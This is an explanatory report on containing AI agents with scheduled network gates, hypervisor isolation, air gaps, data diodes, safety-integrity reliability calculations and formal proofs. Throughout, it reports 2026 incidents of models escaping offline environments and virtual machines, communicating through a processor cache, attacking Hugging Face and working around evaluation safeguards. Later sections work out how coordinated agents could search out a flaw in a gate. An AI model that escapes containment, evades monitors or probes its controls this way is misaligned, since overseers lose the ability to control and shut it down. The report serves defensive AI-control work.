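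NVIDIA also promotes specialised AI models that detect changes in the agent's behaviour, and calls the whole arrangement a "continuously learning security architecture". This doesn't suit a gate outside the learned system, which shouldn't change with training, even if the model being trained is someone else's. An operator could avoid the problem by using fixed rules at night and the learned detectors only during the day.

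These are all a vendor's claims about its own products. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* notes that the company supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that controls them, and calls it an open question whether Sentry will reliably detect and prevent every unwanted action. Separate chips protect against a fault in one of them, but offer less protection against a design mistake that the company makes in both.

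### A policy for the night

Most of these products are for agents at work, so their policies list what an agent may do while it works on a task. Many deployments lack even that list. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* names missing controls on outgoing network traffic as one of four failures that the company's security testers kept finding. The reference design with a virtual machine for each user blocks outgoing traffic by default.

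An agent that only has to process stored material needs a stricter policy, but a much shorter one:

```
while the mode is "offline":
    a call to the model: allow
    reading yesterday's records: allow
    reading or writing in tonight's private folder: allow
    anything else: refuse it and record the attempt
```

No other program may read the private folder until a person or a separate check has released its contents. The rule for the model also needs care, because some providers let a model search the web or run other tools on the provider's own servers. A request to the model's address could then cause an effect that the shop's gate does not check, and Airlock's guarantees do not cover this kind of misuse. The operator has to switch those tools off at the provider or, better, run the model locally.

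Changing the policy at eleven o'clock isn't enough if the agent already has connections open, because a supervisor that checks a connection only when it opens may keep relaying data after the change. Similarly, Airlock's file engine sets the agent's rights when the agent opens a file and keeps them until the file closes. An agent that opened an order file for writing at 10:59 could presumably still write to it after eleven. The safest way to change modes is therefore to end all connections, close all files and restart the agent's sandbox under the night policy.

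The gate should also refuse requests rather than hold them for later. A mail program that can't reach its server commonly keeps the message and tries again. If it kept retrying all night, the supplier would receive the order when the network came back at seven in the morning. Restarting the sandbox again before the gate opens would clear unsent messages from memory but not from the disk, so the private folder shouldn't also serve as an outbox.

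In Airlock, users set policies through a control program in the supervisor's machine, and an external scheduler could change the mode through the same program. According to Help Net Security, a function from NVIDIA's partner ServiceNow lets a business revoke an agent's access within seconds. A scheduler might use this function as a mode signal, though a business would need to test whether revoking access leaves local computation running.

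Even with the right policy, software has to read each request before it can refuse it. The new program that serves files in Airlock has about 2,200 lines of code, and an agent could send it malformed requests all night. If the model runs locally and the night's records are already on the machine, the job needs no network device. The operator can then remove the device from the virtual machine before the job starts, which leaves the agent no network checker to attack, although the hypervisor still has to keep the device out.

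## Disconnecting a model physically while it keeps running

The shop's owner could also stop the midnight order with a plug-in timer that cuts power to the internet router at eleven. The stock agent's computer, on another socket, keeps working but has no internet connection, so it can't send the order for 60 crates, and no software has to read the order to block it.

Like removing the virtual machine's network device, this requires the model and the night's records to be on the shop's own computer. The computer must have no wireless card, or it might join a neighbour's network. A timer that jams during the day will leave the router on. Data centres face the same problems on a larger scale, and the Guillotine design is an attempt to deal with some of them.

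### Separate processors for the model and its supervisor

In an ordinary virtual machine, the agent and the hypervisor take turns on the same processor cores. The hypervisor's work leaves traces in shared caches, from which the agent may be able to infer what the hypervisor has been doing. Mickens and colleagues avoid this by running the model on some cores and the hypervisor on others. Each group has its own memory, and no wires lead from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores are wired to the model's cores and memory, so a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read or change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off.

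The model's cores can't contact a network card or any other device directly. An order to the supplier has to go through a port:

1. The model writes the request into a region of memory that both groups of cores can reach.
2. The write triggers an interrupt, a signal that calls for immediate attention, on a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the network card itself.
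4. The hypervisor core writes the reply into the shared region and interrupts the model's core.

Each port gives access to one device, and the hypervisor decides which ports a model gets. A filter limits the rate of interrupts so that a flood of requests can't tie up the hypervisor.

Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof that the hypervisor's code is correct, like the one for seL4. Such a proof looks more feasible here than for most hypervisors because this one doesn't have to share cores among several guests. But Guillotine has no prototype, and its separate wiring would require new processors.

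Guillotine is also designed for models that have finished training. To prevent a model from improving itself, the hypervisor stops it from adding new code or changing the memory that holds its weights. Overnight training has to change the weights, so using Guillotine for the kitchen robot's network would require relaxing that rule.

### The six isolation levels

| Level | Ports | Processor cores | Cables |
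|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Open, with checks on every request | On | Connected |
| Probation | Restricted, or under closer logging | On | Connected |
| Severed | All closed | On | Connected |
| Offline | None | Off | Disconnected, but undamaged |
| Decapitation | None | Off | Damaged, so someone has to replace them |
| Immolation | None | Destroyed | Destroyed |

"Severed" is the closest to the gate an overnight job needs. The model's cores keep running, and the hypervisor can send the model simulated replies, as the dispatcher did during the re-run.

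However, the hypervisor still enforces this level by refusing to serve the ports, and the network cable stays plugged in. If the model found a flaw that gave it control of a hypervisor core, it could use the cable. Guillotine disconnects cables only at "offline" and the stricter levels, where the model's cores and the hypervisor's cores also lose power. So none of the six levels keeps a model running with its network cable disconnected.

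An engineer could add a level between "severed" and "offline" that disconnects only the outside network, using a cable switch the design already includes. Unlike "severed", this level would have to leave the model with access to the graphics processors.

Relaxing the isolation takes votes from five of the seven administrators, while tightening it takes only three. If a model persuades four administrators to help it, they can't relax the isolation, and the other three can still tighten it. If it persuades a fifth, the five can relax the isolation, and the remaining two can't reverse the decision.

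Requiring five people to approve each reconnection suits emergencies better than a nightly schedule, where they would have to vote at seven every morning and would probably stop checking anything after a few weeks. A timer could handle the routine changes, with a vote only for exceptions such as reconnecting a cluster at two in the morning.

### How long to wait for a heartbeat

Guillotine's control console and hypervisor cores are linked by a periodic signal called a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops, Guillotine goes offline. This covers a crashed console, a cut control cable and an attempt to block the administrators' commands.

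The designer has to decide how long the system should go without a signal before it disconnects. Suppose one side sends a heartbeat every second and the link loses one in a thousand at random. A system that went offline after a single missed heartbeat would do so about 86 times a day. If it waited for three missed heartbeats in a row, a false alarm would come about once in 32 years, but the system would respond a few seconds later in a real emergency. Actual losses come in clusters, because a faulty connector drops many signals together, so false alarms would be more frequent than this.

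A false alarm in Guillotine cuts power to the cores, so a training job would lose all progress since its last saved copy. If a missed heartbeat disconnected only the outside network, a false alarm would do much less damage, and the operator could set a shorter timeout. In either design, a heartbeat shows only that something is still sending it, and a hypervisor under the model's control could keep sending it on time.

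Some researchers would build a similar mechanism into the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread over an AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes each block as a dead man's switch that controls a piece of essential logic. These switches stop the computing itself, so they can't block a model's actions while letting it train overnight. They also require each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which may worry operators of air-gapped data centres, according to the off-switch proposal itself. Such chips would take years to design and longer to replace the old ones.

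### Air gaps, switched links and data diodes

Engineers have several ways to remove or restrict a path in hardware, and they differ in what they let through:

| Connection | What can enter | What can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | What people carry in | What people carry out |
| Switched link, connected | Anything | Anything |
| Switched link, disconnected | Nothing | Nothing |
| Data diode pointing inward | Data | Nothing |
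| Data diode pointing outward | Nothing | Data |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | Anything | A limited amount per second |

An air-gapped system has no cable or radio link to outside networks, but it can still be large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable state attackers. Under it, an air-gapped network may join several data centres and offices through encrypted links, as long as none of them connects to anything else. An agent at one site could therefore still affect machines at another.

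A switched link has a relay in a copper cable or a mechanical switch in an optical one. It carries data both ways when connected and none when disconnected, so it suits a gate that opens in the morning. Like the relay in the kitchen robot's motor supply, the switch should be fail-safe and out of the agent's reach. Cutting the power to a router also disconnects the model if the router is its only link to the outside.

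A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A common type uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has nothing that can send light back, so no software on that side can reverse the flow. Ordinary file transfers don't work across a diode because they depend on the receiver to confirm what has arrived. The sending program therefore repeats the data or adds redundancy, but it can't detect whether a file arrived.

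A diode used as a gate should point inward, so that the night's job can receive new records but can't send an order. A diode pointing outward is useful for sending logs to people who watch the job, but it also lets the agent act if a program at the far end responds to what it receives. If the shop forwarded every log entry marked "order" to the supplier, the stock agent could buy lemonade through its log. Fitting one diode in each direction recreates a two-way link.

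Thiergart and colleagues also use a hardware cap on outgoing data to prevent the theft of a model's weights. A cap like this is good protection against theft but does almost nothing to stop an agent from acting. At one megabit per second, copying out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 93 days, while sending a four-kilobyte order would take about 0.03 seconds.

### What a job needs after the cut

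Cutting the network doesn't affect the mains power, but the cooling may depend on networked controls. These controls need a separate network that the model can't reach, because an agent with access to the cooling equipment could damage the building's computers.

The links between processors have to stay connected, because in a large training run thousands of processors work on different parts of the data and then exchange corrections to the weights. The whole cluster therefore has to be disconnected from everything outside it, while everything inside can still communicate.

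Physical disconnection is hard to reconcile with training spread over several sites. Under the draft SL5 standard, the protected zones that hold the most sensitive models may not connect directly to each other by network, and large transfers between them must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, exchanging corrections to the weights by disk once a day. At two bytes per weight, the corrections for a trillion weights would fit on one drive of about two terabytes. But a cluster that normally exchanges corrections every ten seconds would go from 8,640 exchanges a day to one. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

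Training data has to arrive before the model is disconnected, or come in afterwards on disks or through a diode that only lets data in. The SL5 draft requires a physically separate staging area, where new data is held for automated screening and people review whatever the screening flags. Its developers admit that current screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The gate can't stop a file that corrupts the agent's training, because the harm happens inside the isolated system.

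Software packages need to be stored locally, with fixed versions. The server that holds them must have no internet connection, or the agent may be able to reach the internet through it.

An agent that practises using websites also needs something to practise on. OpenAI has built an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Stored pages are enough for practising a search, but practising a purchase also requires simulating the shop's reply, with the same risk of errors as when the stock agent tried out its new ordering rule.

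### Objections to disconnecting

The most obvious objection to disconnecting a model is the burden on the company. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the safety benefit justified the burden for a company acting alone. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said in September that training uses many different resources and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments.

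Under the SL5 draft, researchers could work from an office in San Francisco over an encrypted link, but the office would have to meet the same physical security rules as the data centre, including a ban on wireless devices and restrictions on unescorted entry. A gate that disconnects the cluster only during scheduled jobs would be cheaper. Researchers could prepare the environments during the day and disconnect the cluster once a job was ready, although a months-long training run would leave them few chances to make changes.

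Data centres often house computers that don't run AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data centre would harm any important non-AI computing. Cutting the building's only network link would have a similar effect. The operator can avoid this by giving the AI cluster its own link, which is far easier before construction than afterwards.

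Disconnecting an agent also deprives it of feedback from the world. This matters little if its job is to tidy stored notes, but more if it is learning to use websites, because the real sites change after someone has copied them. Engadget reports that OpenAI believes training and "most evaluation" don't need the live internet. That seems plausible for basic skills such as filling in forms, but the company also sells agents that browse and use apps for customers, and it can't use cached pages to test how those agents cope with a site that changed yesterday.

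Hidden dependencies are a more practical problem. A program may stop because it can't check its licence, look up an address or get the correct time. The operator can find many of these dependencies by disconnecting the cluster while engineers are present and seeing what breaks. Each missing service then needs a local replacement. Leaving a small exception in the block would be quicker, but an agent may be able to use it too.

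When something breaks at night, people will want to reconnect. If 10,000 AI chips cost $2 an hour each, a job that stops at midnight for lack of one software package wastes $140,000 by seven in the morning. An engineer who could fix that by plugging in a cable would be under considerable pressure to do so. A procedure for carrying in the package on a disk would remove most of that pressure, and a lock on the cable cabinet would help with some of what remains.

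### What laboratories had done by late 2026

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model had got out of the offline environment on 20 September through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October.

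The failure suggests that the offline world was not physically separate at the time, since a configuration mistake can't open a path where there is no physical connection. OpenAI did not say in the statement whether hardware or software now enforces the separation. It said that teams of its own agents had searched for weaknesses and found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying that no route exists. The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to communicate with each other through a processor's cache. Disconnecting the cluster's network cable would have kept both problems inside the cluster without fixing them.

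Engadget reports that OpenAI intends to keep internet access off until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company didn't specify the improvements. OpenAI could therefore end the policy without making any change that outsiders could check.

Anthropic had made a similar move for its evaluations two weeks earlier. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or took actions it should not have on real websites. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company extended its limits on live internet access until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. The company moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. These moves weaken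 Adler's point about a company acting alone, though action by two companies is still not industry-wide.

#### Automated shutdown

OpenAI also told Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui in a letter dated 2 September that it is working on automated shutdown (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). A week earlier, the company had described "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as an end goal in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). For now, monitoring software alerts researchers and security engineers. In the most severe cases, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that sent one order a second could place 1,800 orders in that time.

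Automation would shorten the delay, but the shutdown would still depend on the monitor recognising a problem. Shutdown also ends the job, so operators will hesitate to use it on weak evidence. A scheduled disconnection needs no alarm, because it happens whether or not the agent has done anything wrong.

Disconnecting a model helps its operator keep the ability to shut it down, because the model can't send its weights to other computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while an AI system runs only in data centres, but says that finding copies on other people's computers could be effectively impossible.

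Outsiders have little evidence of how far OpenAI's work on shutdown has progressed. Rep. Greg Casar's office complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company's reply provided the transparency that members of Congress had requested. A bill to require a shutdown capability, the AI Kill Switch Act, was pending in the House in early September, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down, limit or suspend their most powerful systems, according to Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*. A developer could presumably comply by cutting the power, without building a way to disconnect a model that keeps running.

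## How to calculate and test a gate's reliability

If the shop's plug-in timer jams while the router is on, the stock agent has an internet connection all night. This is a dangerous failure, because the gate can no longer block the agent. If the timer jams while the router is off, the shop has no internet in the morning and may lose money. This is a safe failure, because the agent still can't order anything.

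A dangerous failure of the plug-in timer can stay hidden for months, because the router should be on during the day and nobody looks at it at night. Course notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, distinguish "detected" failures, which a device's automatic self-tests find, from "undetected" ones, which the self-tests miss. People still find undetected failures in proof tests, which check the whole device at regular intervals. The test pulses in a robot's safe-torque-off circuit are self-tests. A plug-in timer has none, so its dangerous failures stay hidden until someone checks the router after eleven.

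### Failures per demand and failures per hour

A demand is an occasion when the gate has to block a command. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, rates a device by one of two measures, depending on how often demands come. If they come at most once a year, as for a car's airbag, the measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the device doesn't work when a demand comes. If they come more often, as for a car's brakes, the measure is the average number of dangerous failures per hour (PFH, after an older name).

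Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. PR electronics, another supplier, lists the ranges for the four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
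| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The kitchen robot's network may produce 50 commands a second, or 1.44 million between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. On a normal night none of them reaches the gate, but a routing fault could send them all to the arm. A cautious designer therefore assumes that demands are continuous and uses the hourly measure.

The PFD gives unrealistic results for a gate that faces 50 demands a second. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*, the PFD a device needs is the tolerable accident rate divided by the demand rate. By the same formula, a gate with a PFD of one in 1,000 would allow an accident every 1,000 years at one demand a year, but one every 20 seconds at 50 demands a second. This is unrealistic because a relay blocks every command until its contacts weld together, and then it blocks none. Under continuous demand,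 an accident can follow almost as soon as the gate fails, so the useful measure is how often the gate fails.

Frequent demands also leave little time for repairs. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Calculation of PFH* gives the example of a fault that takes 24 hours to repair in a system with one demand a week. The chance that a demand comes before the repair is finished is about 14%. At 50 commands a second, the next demand comes within 20 milliseconds, so detecting a fault helps only if something else stops the robot immediately.

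### One relay or two

Suppose the gate is a relay in the motor supply, with an undetected dangerous failure rate, λ, of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The owner tests it once a year. For a single relay the formula is very simple:

PFH ≈ λ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is one dangerous failure in about 570 years, which is in the SIL 2 range. A company that had sold 10,000 of these robots would expect 17 or 18 such failures a year.

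With a second relay in series, either one can cut the power, so the gate fails only if both relays fail. The chance that a given relay fails before the next test is about λτ, or 0.18%, where τ is the time between tests (8,760 hours). The chance that both fail is (λτ)². Dividing this by τ gives an hourly rate of λ²τ, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the second relay seems to make dangerous failures about 570 times rarer.

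This assumes that the relays fail independently. But both may come from the same faulty batch, or steam from the dishwasher may corrode both. The usual correction is to assume that a fixed share of dangerous failures, β, disables both relays at once:

PFH ≈ ((1 − β)λ)²τ + βλ

With β at 5%, the first term is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the second is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, for a total of about 1.03 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Common causes account for 97% of this total, so adding the second relay makes dangerous failures only about 19 times rarer.

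Rausand and Lundteigen derive the formula this way. They also give the IEC 61508 version, which follows the order of events: one of the two relays fails, the failure goes unnoticed for half a test interval on average, and the other relay fails during that time. The two versions give the same result if self-tests detect nothing and repairs take no time.

The total is just inside the SIL 3 range. If β were 4%, the rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁹, which is in the SIL 4 range. Engineers usually estimate β from a checklist, so a difference of one percentage point is well within the uncertainty of that estimate.

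Testing the two relays daily would lower the rate only slightly, from 1.03 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.00 × 10⁻⁸. If nobody tested them during a working life of, say, 20 years, a case the chip maker Analog Devices also considers, the rate would rise to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Buying the relays from different makers and mounting them in separate casings would probably lower the rate more than frequent testing, because it would reduce β.

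A gate that operates on a schedule can be more reliable than the formula suggests. Suppose a sensor on each relay shows whether its contacts have opened, and a separate switch cuts the robot's mains supply at eleven if they haven't. A relay that welded during the day then can't cause an accident that night, even if the same event welded both relays. Only failures during the eight-hour night still matter, and contacts that are already apart are unlikely to weld.

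Using the wrong measure can make a gate look better than it is. 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's PFD formulas. With only undetected failures and no repair time, they reduce to λτ/2 for one relay and ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 for two. The same relays then get these ratings:

| Gate | PFD | Range | PFH | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
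| Two relays | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |

A seller who quoted the PFD would be rating each gate one level too high for an agent that may send commands all night.

These figures cover only the relays. The dangerous failure rate of the whole gate is the sum of the rates for its parts, including the timer that supplies the mode signal. If one timer controls both relays and fails dangerously at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the rate for the whole gate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is back in the SIL 2 range. Adding a second timer would then lower the rate more than adding a third relay.

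A low enough number is also not sufficient to reach a level. ABB's *SIL Methodology* explains that reaching one depends on many other steps, such as assessing the hazards and assigning safety requirements to the right parts. The calculation would give the same result if an installer had wired both relays to the wrong motor. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, as does the method for machinery in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems*. That assumption is reasonable for most of a relay's life, but not once its contacts wear out.

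### What failure-free tests can show

Engineers usually estimate a relay's failure rate from records of many identical relays in service. A new gate has no such records, so its maker may try to establish its failure rate by testing.

A gate that fails each demand with the same probability *p* has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent demands without a failure. If the gate passes all *n* demands and this chance is below 5%, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the gate's failure probability is less than *p*. This takes about 3/p demands, so showing a failure probability below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands with no failures. If the gate fails during the test and someone repairs it, the tester has to restart the count, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

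The demands must also be independent, so the test rig has to open and close the gate for each one. At ten seconds per cycle, 30,000 demands take about three and a half days. A rig that sent 50 commands a second to a gate that stayed closed would reach 30,000 in ten minutes, but once the relay's contacts are apart, they are very likely to stay apart from one command to the next, so all those commands would count as little more than one demand.

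To show that a gate's hourly failure rate is no higher than a given limit, the tester needs about 3 divided by that limit in hours of operation, with no failures. A limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 300 million hours, which is about 34,000 years with one gate or 34 years with a thousand gates running at once.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examine this problem for aircraft, where the target may be a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear with 10,000 copies on test. Repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough. In one program they discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding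 the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Their calculation gives much shorter test times for systems that rarely have to decide anything. For the same target, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing on average before its first failure. A program that receives one input a day needs about 16 months if a rig can test each input in a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli set such slow systems aside because aircraft controls have to respond more often. A gate on a timer is a slow system, since it changes state only twice a day. A program that reads every request from an agent has far more inputs to test, because the agent can write almost anything.

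Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a long run without failures. For a person who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of hours the gate has already run without failing. A gate that has worked every night for a year has run for about 2,920 hours. On this evidence alone, the chance that it will last another year is 50%. An owner who wants more confidence than that needs other evidence, such as a very simple design or a long record with the same parts.

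Littlewood and Strigini also consider building a safety function in hardware instead of software. They think this usually doesn't solve the problem, because hardware of the same complexity can contain the same kinds of design mistake. But they allow that building in hardware may force designers to keep things simple, and they compare a software thermostat with a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. By their reasoning, a relay is easy to trust because so little in it can be wrong. A network card with its own processors and software gains much less from being separate hardware.

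Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Butler and Finelli's objection applies to failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. It is quite feasible to show that a gate closes at least 9,999 times in 10,000.

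#### Different programs with the same mistake

A designer might try to avoid long tests by having separate teams write several versions of the gate's program. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that vote once a second, each of which gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the system fails in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If they don't, it could be as high as about 1%.

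John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Separate teams can also make similar mistakes. If two teams wrote checkers for the stock agent from the same list of harmless steps, both checkers would let the agent save files in the folder that the supplier's system reads.

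Using different versions still reduces failures, but by less than you would calculate by multiplying their failure rates. The reduction is also hard to measure by testing. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, they would probably not do so during a 100-year test.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification can replace many tests with a mathematical proof that a program behaves as its specification describes for every possible input. The developers of seL4 have proofs for several properties of their kernel, though not for every property on every processor:

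- The C code behaves exactly as the specification describes.
- The machine code that the processor runs behaves as the C code does.
- A program can't change another's data, interfere with its resources or learn its secrets without authorisation.

The developers report no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009. They have found defects in configurations without a proof, including one for multicore processors, and small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. Much of the unverified code came from the same project, so the proofs, and not just careful programming, probably explain much of the difference.

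seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that could still go wrong. The proofs leave out about 340 lines of low-level code in the version for Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that run at startup. They also assume that the hardware works as the mathematical model predicts.

For a computer that runs AI models, the assumption about direct memory access may matter most. Graphics processors and network cards can read and write memory without going through the main processor. The proofs apply only if such devices are absent or use this access correctly and never, for example, overwrite the kernel, so their drivers need verification too. The proof that secrets don't leak also doesn't cover timing channels, in which one program gets information from how long an operation takes. It may not rule out communication through a processor's cache, which OpenAI's agents managed during training.

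A proof can't correct a bad policy, such as one that lets the stock agent write to the supplier's folder. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini write that proofs apply to a formal description of a product, not to the product in the real world. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. seL4's record since then suggests that at least a small kernel now comes close to being one. A program that only switches a relay at eleven and seven would be much smaller than that kernel.

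### When an agent searches for a flaw

Relay contacts weld because of wear, heat and chance, but a mistake in a gate's program is there from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, calls this kind of failure systematic. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove its cause. Running two copies of the program doesn't help, because both contain the mistake.

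Failure rates can still describe design mistakes if the inputs that trigger them arrive by chance. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. That figure is reassuring if the inputs come from customers who aren't looking for the fault, but it no longer applies when an agent can try unusual inputs all night to find it.

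Suppose each run of an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past a gate. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs gets past is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ:

| Independent runs | Chance that at least one gets past | Average number that get past |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A gate that has passed 30,000 tests without a failure may still have a failure probability just under one in 10,000. An operator who runs 100,000 agents behind it could see about ten get through.

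Copies of one agent are not independent, because they share weights and so tend to try similar things. Suppose each run has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past the gate. In the extreme case, that is the chance that training has taught the model something that defeats the gate, and either every run gets past or none does. The chance of any failure in 100,000 runs would then still be one in 10,000, but a failure would involve all 100,000 runs. Real agents are probably somewhere between this case and full independence, because language models choose their outputs partly at random and different runs of the same model take different steps.

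If the agents can exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they can also search more efficiently. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 possible requests gets past the gate. Agents that choose requests at random have a 63% chance of finding it in 10,000 tries, while agents that keep a shared list of failed requests are certain to find it. After 9,000 failures, the next try by agents with a shared list has a one in 1,000 chance of success. When one agent succeeds, it can tell the others, and their chance of success rises to nearly 100%. A single agent that remembers its attempts from one night to the next has much the same advantage.

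An operator can limit the agent's search for a way past the gate by ending the job after a set number of blocked attempts. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding and the job stops after ten, the agent's chance of getting past in one night is about 0.1%. But a harmless program that keeps trying to check for updates would also end the job.

Giving the agent less to search is more reliable. A relay under the control of an external timer doesn't read the agent's commands, so even a very capable agent can't find a command that opens it. The relay's failure rate should stay about the same when a stronger model replaces the old one. (An agent could speed up the wear a little if the contacts had to interrupt a heavy motor current every night, which is another reason to lower the arm first.)

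By contrast, a program that reads requests may become less reliable with each new model, even if nobody changes its code. A stronger agent is a new environment for the gate, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can't use tests of a program in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

### Guidance for safety systems around AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the main international guidance on using AI in and around safety systems. It is informative, according to the certifier Nemko, so nobody has to follow it. The text from the Bureau of Indian Standards sorts AI into four usage levels by how it can affect a safety function:

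| Usage level | Where the AI is | When it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the safety system | During development only |
| B | In the tools that engineers use to develop the safety system | During development only |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | During development only |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient separation | Also during operation |

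A gated agent that sends commands all night changes how often a safety system has to act, which is one of the report's examples of level C. An agent behind a relay would otherwise seem to belong in level D, the only level that would let it train overnight.

The hourly measure avoids this difficulty because it already assumes continuous demands, so the agent can't worsen the gate's rating by sending more commands. A designer could therefore argue that the agent belongs in level D. That argument is strong for a relay but much weaker for a gate that reads requests, because the content of each request matters as well as the number. The report gives separation by a sandbox or a hypervisor as an example of level D, but the doubts about whether virtual machines can hold a capable agent apply to that example too.

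The report also favours designing the whole system to tolerate failures rather than only improving the AI. It suggests, for example, a simple backup without AI that switches the power off when a monitor detects an unsafe condition. It warns that a model that keeps learning gradually drifts from the behaviour engineers tested. This is another reason to keep learned components out of the gate.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, describes the first part as requirements, which will cover non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe. A hardware gate is one such function. The third part will contain examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

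According to BSI, the series will also include general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. An agent that looks for flaws in its own gate poses a problem similar to the outside threats people usually have in mind, such as someone tampering with a robot's inputs. A designer who plans only for hardware faults such as worn relays and loose wires will miss this problem.

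## How containment failed in 2026

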